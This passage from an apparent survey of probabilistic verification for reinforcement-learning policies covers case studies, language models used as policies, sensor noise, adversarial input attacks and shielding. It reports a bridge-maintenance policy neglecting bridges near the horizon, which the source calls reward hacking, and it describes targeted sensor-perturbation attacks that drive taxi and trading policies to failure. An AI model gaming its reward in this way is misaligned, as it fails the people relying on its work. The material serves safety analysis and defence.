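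The sepsis results have limited medical relevance. The patient records reflect hospital practice between 2001 and 2012, and clustering discards much of the detail about individual patients. Choudhary and colleagues intended the model for comparing learning algorithms and warn against using it to guide treatment.

### Bridge maintenance

The bridge policy is a better test of what reinforcement learning achieves by itself, because the network had no optimal policy to imitate. The model is largely artificial, though. Gross extended Wei and colleagues' model of a single bridge to three bridges, each with a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Only the deterioration probabilities for conditions 4 to 7 come from the earlier model, where they describe stay cables. Every year, the policy chooses one action for each bridge: no work (0 units), minor maintenance (1 unit), major maintenance (2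 units) or replacement (4 units). The budget is 10 units and renews every four years.

| Event within 20 years | Trained policy | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails (condition 0) | 0.0355 | 0 |
| A bridge becomes critical (condition 2 or below) | 0.1191 | 0 |
| A bridge becomes poor | 0.3616 | 0 |
| The budget reaches zero | 0.0000012 | 0 |

Gross computed the minimum for each row separately. The minimum in the last row is easy to achieve, because a policy that never repairs anything never spends its budget.

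Gross interprets the last row as careful spending, but the fallback rule for unavailable actions could also explain it. The network's most common choice, made in about a third of the states, costs 4 units. After two such years only 2 units remain, too few to afford that choice again. If the network makes it anyway, the rule substitutes the first available action, which is to do nothing, so the budget would stay at 2 and never reach zero. Gross reports that the policy never chooses to leave all three bridges alone, which would fit this explanation if the count covers the network's choices and not the actions carried out. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

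Another experiment tested whether the policy neglects the bridges towards the end of the twenty years. Gross left the model unchanged but altered the network's input so that the year always appeared to be one of the last four. The failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754, so the policy maintains the bridges less well when its input indicates that the end is near. Gross calls this reward hacking, where a policy exploits a gap between the reward and what its designer wanted. The policy receives no reward in the final year, which encourages this behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original failure probability this behaviour causes, because the altered policy neglects the bridges for all twenty years.

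The results of two further tests seem to conflict over the first bridge. One test measured how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each input. The first bridge's condition had the strongest average effect of the three bridge conditions, and it had more effect than the second bridge's condition even when only the second bridge was in bad condition. When only the third bridge was in bad condition, the third bridge's condition ranked sixth of the seven inputs. Gross concludes that the policy is biased towards the first bridge. In the other test, Gross reduced the first bridge's ten possible conditions to three in the network's input, and the failure probability barely changed, from 0.03547 to 0.03542.

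The results are compatible because a network's scores can change considerably without changing which action scores highest. Sensitivity scores can therefore help find possible problems, but only a recomputed probability shows whether those problems affect safety. The bridges also differ, so some difference in attention could be justified. Computing a separate failure probability for each bridge would test the suspected bias directly.

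Gross also changed every bridge replacement to major maintenance, and the failure probability stayed at 3.55%. Replacing bridges therefore doesn't make this policy safer, although a better policy might still make use of it. All the results come from one network and one training run, so they don't show how often this training method produces such flaws.

### Language models that choose the actions

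A language model can act as a policy without any training for the task. Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on three tasks and compared them with networks trained by reinforcement learning. An encoder turns each state into a prompt, a fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same answer, and a parser extracts the action. If the parser finds no action, it uses a default. The prompt for Frozen Lake describes how the 16 squares are numbered, where the holes and the goal are, and how often the agent slips, followed by an instruction to reply with only the name of an action.

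The table gives the probability of the unwanted event, with the number of reachable states in brackets:

| Policy | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls into water | Stock market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
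| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Trained network | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Four of the models did hardly better on Frozen Lake than an agent that picks each direction at random, which falls into the water with probability 0.986 (calculated by solving the equations for this grid). The trained network is close to the best possible policy, which reaches the goal with probability 0.822.

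Mistral's perfect score is misleading. The goal is six moves from the start, so any run that reaches it must visit at least seven squares, but Mistral's policy can reach only four. The table therefore implies that this policy never reaches the goal, though Gross and colleagues don't point this out. The chain's ten transitions are consistent with an agent that always answers "up". Such an agent would bump against the upper edge and slip back and forth along the top row, where there are no holes.

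Several other zeros are equally weak evidence of skill. A trader who never buys a stock can't go bankrupt, and the only goal in the taxi prompt is to avoid running out of fuel, so the taxi doesn't need to carry passengers. In two states of the taxi task, DeepSeek-R1 gave an unusable answer and the default action took over, so its zero might have changed without that default or with a different one. The three taxis that ran out of fuel each had 11 reachable states, as expected if they drove until a full tank of 10 units was empty.

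Querying the models took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, the smallest of the five, needed over four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, probably because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The trained network's chain took less than a second.

Gross and colleagues used one prompt per task and did not try to optimise it, so better prompts might have improved the results. They also fixed the seed, which selects just one of the many policies a model could produce. They could not verify the policy that samples its answers because Ollama, the software that ran the models, did not provide next-word probabilities. The models are small and, by 2026 standards, old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current language models could do. The same method would work for any model fast enough to query in every reachable state.

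### Language models that write the network

In a 2026 preprint, Gross used a language model to write all the weights of a small policy network in advance. The network alone then chooses the actions. Verification is as fast as for any other small network because it requires no further queries to the language model.

Writing weights by hand is possible because ReLU neurons can express exact rules about whole numbers. For a state variable f and a whole number c, two neurons compute

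max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c),

which is 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise. To test whether a taxi has at least 4 units of fuel, set c to 4. With 3 units the result is 0 − 0 = 0, and with 7 units it is 4 − 3 = 1. A neuron in the next layer can combine two such tests g₁ and g₂ into max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. A large weight from that neuron to an action's output then makes the network choose the action whenever both conditions hold.

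The prompt contains the environment's PRISM code, the requirement and the shape of the network. The language model outputs the weights and a list of 5 to 20 states with the action the network should choose in each, and a program checks whether the network chooses those actions. In an optional second stage, the language model receives the states in which the network fails to choose an optimal action and edits the weights. In the third stage, Storm verifies the network, and the language model can revise the network if it violates the requirement.

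Gross tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, both much newer than the models in the previous experiment. Each model wrote three networks for each of three tasks: reaching the goal on Frozen Lake, completing two taxi jobs, and raising a trader's capital from 5 to 50. All 18 networks reached the highest possible probability of success, which is 0.822 on Frozen Lake and 1 on the other two tasks. They did so after the first stage, before the language models had received any optimal actions or feedback from Storm.

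Language models do much better here than in the earlier Frozen Lake tests, but the models are newer and the setup is also different. The earlier models had to answer separately for each state from a short description, whereas here the language model receives the full transition model and can plan the whole policy before writing anything.

The language model was less reliable at writing the network's weights than at planning the policy. Of its 95 answers, 40 had the wrong shape, usually because a matrix had one or two rows too many or too few, and the program asked for new ones. Six networks still failed the check of intended actions after all retries, and the program accepted them anyway. One of these matched the language model's intended actions in only 7 of 15 states and met its requirement with probability 0 until the second stage repaired it.

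Two of the six taxi networks had probability 0 of completing a third job. One of them, Kimi's, chose an optimal action in every state of the two-job dataset. That dataset stops when the second job is done, so it includes none of the states in which the network failed.

The experiments are small, with only three runs for each combination of task and language model and no network with more than two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The environment models are public, so the language models may have seen them, or policies for them, during training. Storm can also compute an optimal policy for every task directly. This provides an exact standard for judging the written networks, but the experiments don't show whether the approach would work where no such standard is available.

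### Why state accuracy and run probability diverge

Gross also asked the language models for taxi policies that meet the fuel-reserve requirement. All six runs ended with a network that met it with probability 1. In one run, DeepSeek's first network already did so, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The second stage raised that share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After one round of feedback from Storm, the probability returned to 1.

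Accuracy here is the share of states in which the network's top-scoring action is optimal, meaning that the best possible probability is still attainable after taking it. This includes states that the policy never reaches, but excludes those in which the requirement is already decided.

A robot's accuracy can be very different from its probability of arriving. Suppose a robot has to walk through a corridor of 100 cells. If it turns back in one of them, it is right in 99% of the cells but never arrives. Now suppose there are also 150 cells beside the corridor that the robot never enters. If it is right in every corridor cell and wrong in all the others, its accuracy is 40%, but it always arrives.

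The same point can be made exactly. As before, let v(s) be the highest probability of success from state s. The loss ℓ(s) is the amount by which the policy's action lowers it:

ℓ(s) = v(s) − Σ Tr(s, π(s), s′) · v(s′).

If n(s) is the expected number of visits to s in a run, then the policy falls short of the best possible probability by

Σ n(s) · ℓ(s),

provided that runs don't go on forever in states from which success is still possible.

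The ledge robot succeeds if it reaches Goal without crashing. The best policy goes back from Ledge, and succeeds with probability about 0.878 from there and 0.976 from Start. Pushing succeeds with probability 0.6, so choosing it at Ledge lowers the success probability there by 0.278. A robot that pushes visits Ledge 0.2 times per run on average, so its success probability from Start is lower than the best policy's by 0.2 × 0.278, or about 0.056. This matches the difference between 0.976 and its actual success probability of 0.92. Its accuracy is 50%, because it makes the right choice at Start and the wrong one at Ledge.

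Accuracy leaves out both factors in this sum. It weights a state that no run visits the same as one that every run passes through, and a harmless mistake the same as a fatal one. The two taxi networks mentioned earlier that were right in only 39% of the states still completed both jobs because none of their mistakes affected the result. The network with 98.4% accuracy was wrong in at most about 110 states, but a single unavoidable mistake would have been enough to ruin every run.

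Even 100% accuracy does not guarantee success, because of the condition about runs that go on forever. The robot that always waits makes no mistakes in this sense but never reaches Goal. A taxi could similarly circle through the gas station forever. Gross doesn't say whether the 98.4% network failed because of such a loop or a wrong action on its route.

Accuracy is still informative if the policy may end up in states it doesn't normally reach. A taxi policy that chooses the right action in only 39% of states could fail if someone moves the taxi to a different part of the grid. An engineer who expects such disturbances can add them to the model and recompute the probability.

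### Noise inside the policy

In all these studies the policy worked as designed, but hardware errors, a particular concern for quantum computers, can also change a policy's choices. A quantum circuit can serve as a memoryless stochastic policy by encoding the state in its qubits and using measurements to determine the probability of each action. Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, simulated such circuits on an ordinary computer with a possible error after every gate. The simulation gives exact action probabilities, and COOL-MC uses these to build a Markov chain in its usual way.

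Without noise, the quantum policies did slightly worse than ordinary networks in all three tasks. In Freeway, for example, they crossed the road safely with probability 0.621, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary network. Errors that flip a qubit's value and depolarising noise, which pushes the circuit towards random output, both lowered the success probability in every task. But mild amplitude damping, in which qubits lose energy, raised the success probability in a small navigation task to 27% above the ordinary network's.

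That improvement is weak evidence that noise is useful, because Gross did not try to train good policies. On Frozen Lake, the quantum policy reached the goal with probability 0.03, although 0.822 is possible and random moves achieve 0.014. Almost any change can improve a policy that is far from optimal. The method requires the noise to be the same at every step. If errors depend on how long the hardware has been running, the current state no longer determines the action probabilities, so the policy is not memoryless.

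## What a positive verdict covers and what it leaves out

A positive verdict means that this policy meets this formula in this model from these initial states, up to the numerical or statistical error of the method. For the ledge robot that chooses "short" and "back", the probability of ever entering Crash from Start is 1/41, or about 0.0244, which is below the limit of 0.05. The table changes one part of this statement at a time.

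| What changes | Example | Probability | Limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Crash from Start under "short" and "back" | 0.0244 | Met |
| Model | "Short" leads to Ledge with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 0.0625 | Exceeded |
| Initial state | Someone switches the robot on at Ledge | 0.122 | Exceeded |
| Observation | A sensor fault makes the network push on every visit to Ledge | 0.08 | Exceeded |
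| Policy | The controller samples its action and pushes with probability 0.45 | 0.0522 | Exceeded |
| Formula | The robot must not even enter Ledge | 0.2 | Exceeded |
| Exposure | At least one crash in 100 independent runs | 0.92 | Exceeded |

A change of initial state is the easiest to handle, because the model checker computes a probability for every state in the chain. The engineer only has to read off the value for each possible starting state, after adding any that are missing from the chain. An average over starting states can be misleading. If nine runs in ten begin at Start and the tenth begins at Ledge, the average crash probability is about 0.034, which meets the limit, even though the runs from Ledge have a crash probability of 0.122.

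### Wrong transition probabilities

If "short" leads to Ledge with probability p, the robot crashes with probability

0.1p / (1 − 0.9p).

This reaches 0.05 when p is about 0.345. The engineer therefore only needs to know that p is below 0.345, not that it is exactly 0.2. When the limit is close to the computed value, much smaller errors matter.

For larger models, the engineer can recompute the result for a range of values. Gross suggests doing this for the platelet policy, to see how it would perform under seasonal changes in demand or a pandemic, without retraining it. Repeating the check takes little computation for a memoryless policy. If the new probabilities make no new transitions possible, the program can reuse the network's outputs and only has to solve the equations again. Gross and his co-authors did something similar when they checked trained taxi policies in cars with different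 fuel tanks.

COOL-MC can train a policy in one environment and verify it on a separate model, without assuming any formal relation between the two. If the simulator and the model differ in how slippery the ground is, the verdict applies only to the model. Both may also differ from the real ground.

An interval MDP, introduced earlier as a way to group states, can also represent uncertainty about the environment. Suppose the engineer knows only that "short" leads to Ledge with probability 0.15 to 0.25, and that "back" fails with probability 0.05 to 0.15. The crash probability is highest when both values are at the upper end of their ranges, where it is 0.0476. The robot therefore meets its limit for every combination of values in the ranges.

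*Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (2021) describes this kind of uncertainty as an adversary who changes transition probabilities to make a requirement fail. For a fixed deterministic memoryless policy, the paper reduces the problem to the corresponding one on a Markov chain, so the network adds no difficulty once the chain has been built.

Separate ranges can be too pessimistic when the same cause affects several probabilities. Suppose a heavier load makes the robot drift onto the ledge more often but gives it a better grip when it goes back. The engineer doesn't know the load, which a number w between −0.1 and 0.1 describes:

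- "Short" leads to Ledge with probability 0.2 + w.
- "Back" fails with probability 0.1 − w/2.

An interval MDP allows a probability of 0.3 for the ledge together with 0.15 for a failed return, although no load produces both. Its worst-case crash probability is 0.060, which exceeds the limit. A parametric MDP keeps the two formulas, with w as an unknown parameter. The highest crash probability for any load is then about 0.025, so the robot passes.

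### Learning the ranges from data

Engineers can estimate the ranges by trying each action many times. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier to plan simulations, then gives the range for an outcome seen in a fraction p̂ of n trials, with confidence 1 − δ:

p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Suppose the robot takes the short route 1,000 times and lands on the ledge in 20% of the trials, then tries to go back from the ledge 1,000 times and crashes in 10%. The second set of trials is best run on a padded copy of the ledge, since it involves about 100 crashes. For 95% confidence that the ranges for both probabilities are correct, each range gets a δ of 0.025 and so extends 0.047 to either side of the measured rate. The worst-case crash probability is then 0.0459, and the robot passes. With only 500 trials of each action, the worst case is 0.0569 and the result is inconclusive.

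The verdict is now that, with 95% confidence in the data, a run crashes with probability at most 0.0459. The remaining 5% covers samples for which a range misses the true value, and in that case the bound may be wrong by any amount. Such results are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

Some common ways of learning a model give weaker guarantees. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three methods. The first takes a single best estimate for each probability and ignores its uncertainty. The second computes PAC ranges as above. The third starts with a guessed range and a strength for that guess, then adjusts the range as data arrive. All three approach the true probabilities as visits to every transition increase, but only the PAC ranges carry a guarantee for a finite amount of data.

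A model with thousands of transitions needs a lot of data, because the ranges for all its probabilities must hold at once. Known structure reduces the amount. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) presents a method that learns the behaviour of separate parts of the state instead of the state as a whole. For example, if three bridges each have ten possible conditions and deteriorate independently, an engineer has to estimate 30 probabilities for one combination of conditions and repairs, instead of 1,000 in the joint model. The method bounds worst-case performance in the unknown MDP after any number of samples, so the engineer can stop collecting data at any point.

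Parametric models help for a related reason. If the same slip probability applies in 100 cells of a grid, treating it as one parameter pools the data from all of them, which makes the range a tenth as wide. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) turns the observed frequencies into a set of plausible parameter values with a PAC guarantee. The exact set is hard to compute with, so the method encloses it in simpler shapes with flat sides, which can loosen the bounds but keeps them correct. In the paper's experiments, the resulting uncertainty was still substantially smaller than with separate intervals.

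*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* derives these guarantees for all LTL formulas, not just reachability, when the intervals come from sampled data.

Widening the ranges does not make up for a state missing from the model. If the model has no state for a second robot on the route, data about slipping will not show the risk of a collision. The ranges also don't protect against data from the wrong place or season, because the inequality assumes that the trials come from the same process that the controller will later run in. The Markov assumption needs checking too. If the robot's tyres wear down over a hundred trips and the state doesn't record their condition, the probability of slipping changes as they wear, so there is no single value to estimate.

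### Errors in what the network observes

The ledge network chooses an action from a sensor reading, so a wrong reading can produce a wrong action. If random errors make the robot push on one in ten visits to Ledge, the crash probability rises from 0.0244 to about 0.031. If someone can deliberately cause the error on every visit, the probability rises to 0.08.

Random errors fit into the Markov chain. Let C(ŝ | s) be the probability that the sensors report state ŝ when the true state is s. The transition probability is then

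P(s, s′) = Σ C(ŝ | s) · Tr(s, π(ŝ), s′),

where the sum runs over the possible reports ŝ. The policy reacts to the report, while the environment moves from the true state.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) obtained such probabilities for TaxiNet, a network that uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line. The study ran the network on 11,108 test samples and counted how often the network reported each value for each true value. This method needed no mathematical model of the camera and no access to the network's internals. The estimates depend on how well the test images represent those the camera will capture in use.

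The formula also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Under that assumption, a camera that misses an obstacle in each frame with probability 0.1 misses it in ten consecutive frames once in ten billion cases, but a smudge on the lens can make it miss all ten. To represent a persistent fault like this, the model's state has to include the condition of the sensor.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use ranges for the error probabilities instead of single numbers. One of their examples is Mountain Car, in which a car must gain momentum between two hills to reach the top of one. A vision network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second network chooses the throttle. They divide positions and speeds into small regions, count the estimation errors in each region and compute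 a confidence interval for each error frequency. They use these intervals to build an interval MDP, and a model checker computes the worst case. The method requires the car's dynamics and the controller to be known, so the data only need to cover perception.

They then test whether the result still applies in a new environment, such as one with different lighting. For each region, they use new data to compute the probability that the true error rates lie inside the old intervals. In their experiments, these probabilities clearly separated familiar conditions from changed ones.

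In practice, Peper and colleagues combine the regions' values into one figure by taking the median. The lowest value would be more cautious, but regions with few data points pull it down. With the median, up to half the regions can fit worse than the reported figure, and the dangerous ones may be among them. Their theorem covers only the most conservative version of their method. Even the lowest value overstates the confidence that all regions fit. If 100 regions each fit independently with probability 0.99, the probability that they all fit is 0.37.

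Another approach bounds the size of the error. Conformal prediction uses a set of measured errors to pick a value that a new error will exceed with at most a chosen probability, provided that the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones. With 999 measured errors, the 950th smallest is such a bound for a probability of 5%. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) computes a separate bound for each region of the state space, because a vision network may be less accurate in some regions than in others, and a single bound would have to be large enough for the worst region. The method also chooses the regions so that the errors enlarge the set of reachable states as little as possible.

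Dong and colleagues measured the effect of noise on their wheeled robot by adding random errors of increasing size to its laser readings. The robot became less likely to finish its mission without a crash. It also recovered less often from situations of critical risk, meaning that a smaller share of the runs that reached such a situation ended safely.

But one of Dong and colleagues' measures, "resilience", appeared to improve as sensor noise increased. It describes how far the robot strays into risky situations during a successful mission. They suggest that it improved partly because the worst runs ended in a crash and were left out of the calculation. Anyone who looked at resilience alone would conclude that a noisier sensor made the robot perform better.

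### Deliberate disturbances

A person who tampers with a sensor can choose the most harmful error at each step. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) compute how likely such a person could make an unwanted event. They allow one input to be wrong by up to a fixed amount ε. As with the taxi's imprecise fuel sensor, their program builds an MDP that allows every action the network would choose for some reading within ε of the true one. Storm then computes the highest probability of the event in that MDP.

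They compared this worst case with two practical attacks. A general attack uses the network's gradients to shift all its inputs in the direction most likely to change its decision. A targeted attack shifts only one input this way, and the attacker can choose that input by how strongly it affects the formula. In the examples below, the unwanted event had probability 0 without any disturbance.

| Disturbed input | Unwanted event | General attack | Targeted attack | Worst case |
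|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi's fuel level, by up to 2 units | Runs out of fuel with a passenger on board | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Taxi's "done" flag, by up to 1 | Drives around forever with a passenger after the first job | 0 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Trader's selling price, by up to 1 | Goes bankrupt | 0 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

An engineer who tried only the general attack would have found all three policies robust. In the first row, a fuel gauge error of at most two units is enough to strand a passenger every time. The worst-case calculation for the fuel level took 25 seconds, but it runs out of memory sooner than the practical attacks because it has to build an MDP, while they need only a Markov chain.

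The worst case can also be too pessimistic for ordinary faults, because it allows the gauge to read two units high in one state and two units low in the next, whichever does more harm. A gauge that always reads two units high changes the network's input in a fixed way, so the policy remains deterministic and memoryless, and COOL-MC can compute the exact probability that the property holds.

Gross and colleagues trained the policy for 5,000 further episodes with the attack on the "done" flag. This attack no longer had any effect afterward, but attacks on each of the other inputs now changed the probability from 0 to 1. A policy repaired against one disturbance therefore needs a new check against all the others.

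### Changes to the policy

Retraining produces a new policy, which the verdict doesn't cover, even if the average reward stays the same. So does sampling actions instead of taking the top-scoring one, or changing the fallback rule for unavailable actions. A proof about a controller extracted from a network doesn't cover the network itself, and a controller that keeps learning in use soon differs from the one the engineer verified.

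The earlier calculations with ranges do not help much here. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* points out that an attacker who alters a deterministic policy makes the chain jump from one set of transition probabilities to another, while altering the environment's probabilities can change the chain gradually. A tiny change to one weight may leave every action unchanged or turn "back" into "push".

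The most reliable remedy is to verify the exact program that will run, with its final weights, and to do so again after every update. When the chain is small, verification takes seconds or minutes, so it can be routine before each release.

Different hardware may round numbers differently. For a deterministic policy on a finite chain, an engineer can check whether this could change the chosen action by recording the gap between the two highest scores in every reachable state. If rounding can change a score by at most r and the gap is more than 2r, every machine chooses the same action. In states with a smaller gap, the program can keep every action that might score highest and use Storm to compute the worst case. For the sepsis model, this means checking 717 gaps.

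### Harm that the formula misses

The model's labels can fail to capture the harm that matters. In the platelet model, "stock empty" is false when one unit remains, even if two patients each need a unit. A policy could satisfy a strict bound on empty stock and still leave patients untreated. Verification would not reveal this, because the calculation would be correct.

The requirement can also cover too short a period, as with the taxi networks that completed two jobs and then failed at a third. A policy can also satisfy it without doing anything useful. Dong and colleagues give the example of a policy that drives a vehicle in circles, which is safe but unacceptable. They therefore check several properties of the same robot, including how far it strays into risky situations on the way to its goal.

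One useful check is to test the formula on obviously bad policies. If a robot that always waits passes, the requirement needs a second part about reaching the goal. Another check is to sample runs that satisfy the formula and show them to people who know the job, such as the hospital's blood bank staff. If they name a harm that the labels miss, the modeller can add a label for it and verify the policy again. If the state lacks the information needed for that label, such as the number of patients waiting, the modeller has to add that to the state too.

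### Many runs

If each run has a 1/41 risk of a crash, the probability of at least one crash in 100 independent runs is 1 − (40/41)¹⁰⁰, or about 92%, and the expected number of crashes is about 2.4. Keeping the probability of any crash in 100 runs below 5% would require a risk per run below about 0.0005, which is nearly 50 times lower than 1/41.

Real runs are often not independent. Icy weather may affect all of a day's trips, and an error in the model affects every robot that uses the policy. The expected number of crashes in 100 runs is still 100 times the average risk per run, and the probability of at least one crash cannot exceed that number. But dependence can make crashes cluster, which matters if a hospital or rescue service can cope with only one failure at a time.

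The remedy is to choose the period first and derive the limit from it. If the owner plans 100 trips and tolerates a 5% chance of a crash on any of them, the formula should cover all 100 trips, and the state should include a trip counter and any conditions the trips share. The bridge study did this when it covered failures within twenty years instead of within one. For a fleet, someone also has to decide whether the limit applies to each robot or to all of them together.

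### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

A shield is a program that checks each action before the controller carries it out and replaces any that are too dangerous. In the sepsis study, a shield restricted the policy to optimal actions during training. Shields can also remain in place after training.

To build a shield for the ledge, an engineer first computes the lowest crash probability achievable after each action. After "short" it is 0.02, because the robot can go back from Ledge and then wait at Start forever. At Ledge it is 0.1 after "back" and 0.4 after "push". A shield that blocks every action with a value above 0.2 blocks only "push". Storm can then compute the highest crash probability over all policies that use only the remaining actions, which is 1/41.

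That result holds for any network behind the shield, including one that is retrained later or has memory. Shielding may be the only practical way to get a guarantee for a large recurrent network. The shield has to work correctly, but it is a table, which is far easier to check than a network.

The engineer has to choose the threshold carefully. If it is 0.01, the shield blocks "short" and the robot never leaves Start. If it is 0.05, both actions at Ledge are too dangerous, so the shield needs a rule for that case, such as allowing the safer one. A limit on each action also doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, so the engineer still has to verify the complete system. For example, if an action has a 0.01 chance of causing a crash, a robot that repeats it 100 times crashes with probability 0.63.

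Shields depend on a model just as verification does. If the true probability that "short" leads to Ledge is 0.4, the shield described above still permits "short" and "back", and the crash probability is 0.0625. A shield that shares a faulty sensor with the network may also look up the wrong state, which is a reason to give the shield its own sensor.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses the case where no model is available at the start, by learning an MDP from data and building the shield from it. What the shield blocks then depends on the choice of estimator. After five crash-free trials of an action, a point estimate of the risk may be near 0, while a 95% PAC interval still extends up to 0.6. A shield based on the point estimate could allow a dangerous action, while one based on the upper end of the interval would block almost everything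 until more data arrived.

Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have so far demonstrated shielding mainly in small, discrete tasks. They also observe that adding safety certificates or similar components to a learned policy moves the work of verification elsewhere without removing it.

### Open environments

The modeller decides everything that can happen on the robot's ledge and the taxi's grid. Researchers disagree about whether guarantees of this kind can extend to open environments such as streets, hospitals and the internet, where things can happen that the modeller did not include.

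*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems much more general than a taxi controller can be verified in a similar way. Its framework has the same parts as policy verification. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider tests alone too weak for such systems, because a test covers only the situations that someone thought to try. They also expect AI to help build world models and find proofs, which would otherwise take an enormous amount of expert work.

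Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the model resembles it. He accepts that formal proofs are useful for software. But the AI threats people fear most, such as engineered pathogens, work through human bodies and whole societies, which he considers too complex to model in the necessary detail. Even with a good model, prediction would require accurate data about the present state of the world. He therefore expects no strong guarantees against these threats in the near future.

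Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered this and other criticisms in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). In her view, the approach does not need a perfect model of everything. A world model can be limited to the task at hand, and it can represent uncertainty, for example by using a set of possibilities instead of a single prediction. The approach also does not require a proof about the inner workings of a huge network, because a verifier can instead check the network's output, such as a plan or code.

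Both sides accept that a guarantee is only as good as its model, so much of the disagreement is about how good models can become. An engineer can always build a cautious model of an open environment, but its bounds may be useless. If the engineer knows nothing about how often "back" fails, the range for its failure probability is 0 to 1 and the bound on the crash probability is 0.2, which is correct but far above the limit. Ammann's reply works for environments where the ranges can be wide enough to include the true probabilities and still narrow enough to give a useful bound, which looks least likely in Dickson's examples.

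Work on learned controllers shows both the value and the limits of verifying against an incomplete model. Dong and colleagues note that engineers usually have no formal model of a robot's environment, and consider it unlikely that a probabilistic model could capture everything the robot might do. They still obtained useful results by modelling only the robot's level of risk. Katz and colleagues proved a bound for aircraft collision avoidance, which involves human pilots, by modelling the pilots as worse than they expected real ones to be. Their model contains only two aircraft, so the bound does not cover encounters with a third. An operator can sometimes deal with such a limit by restricting the environment, for instance by keeping other traffic away, which may be easier than modelling it.
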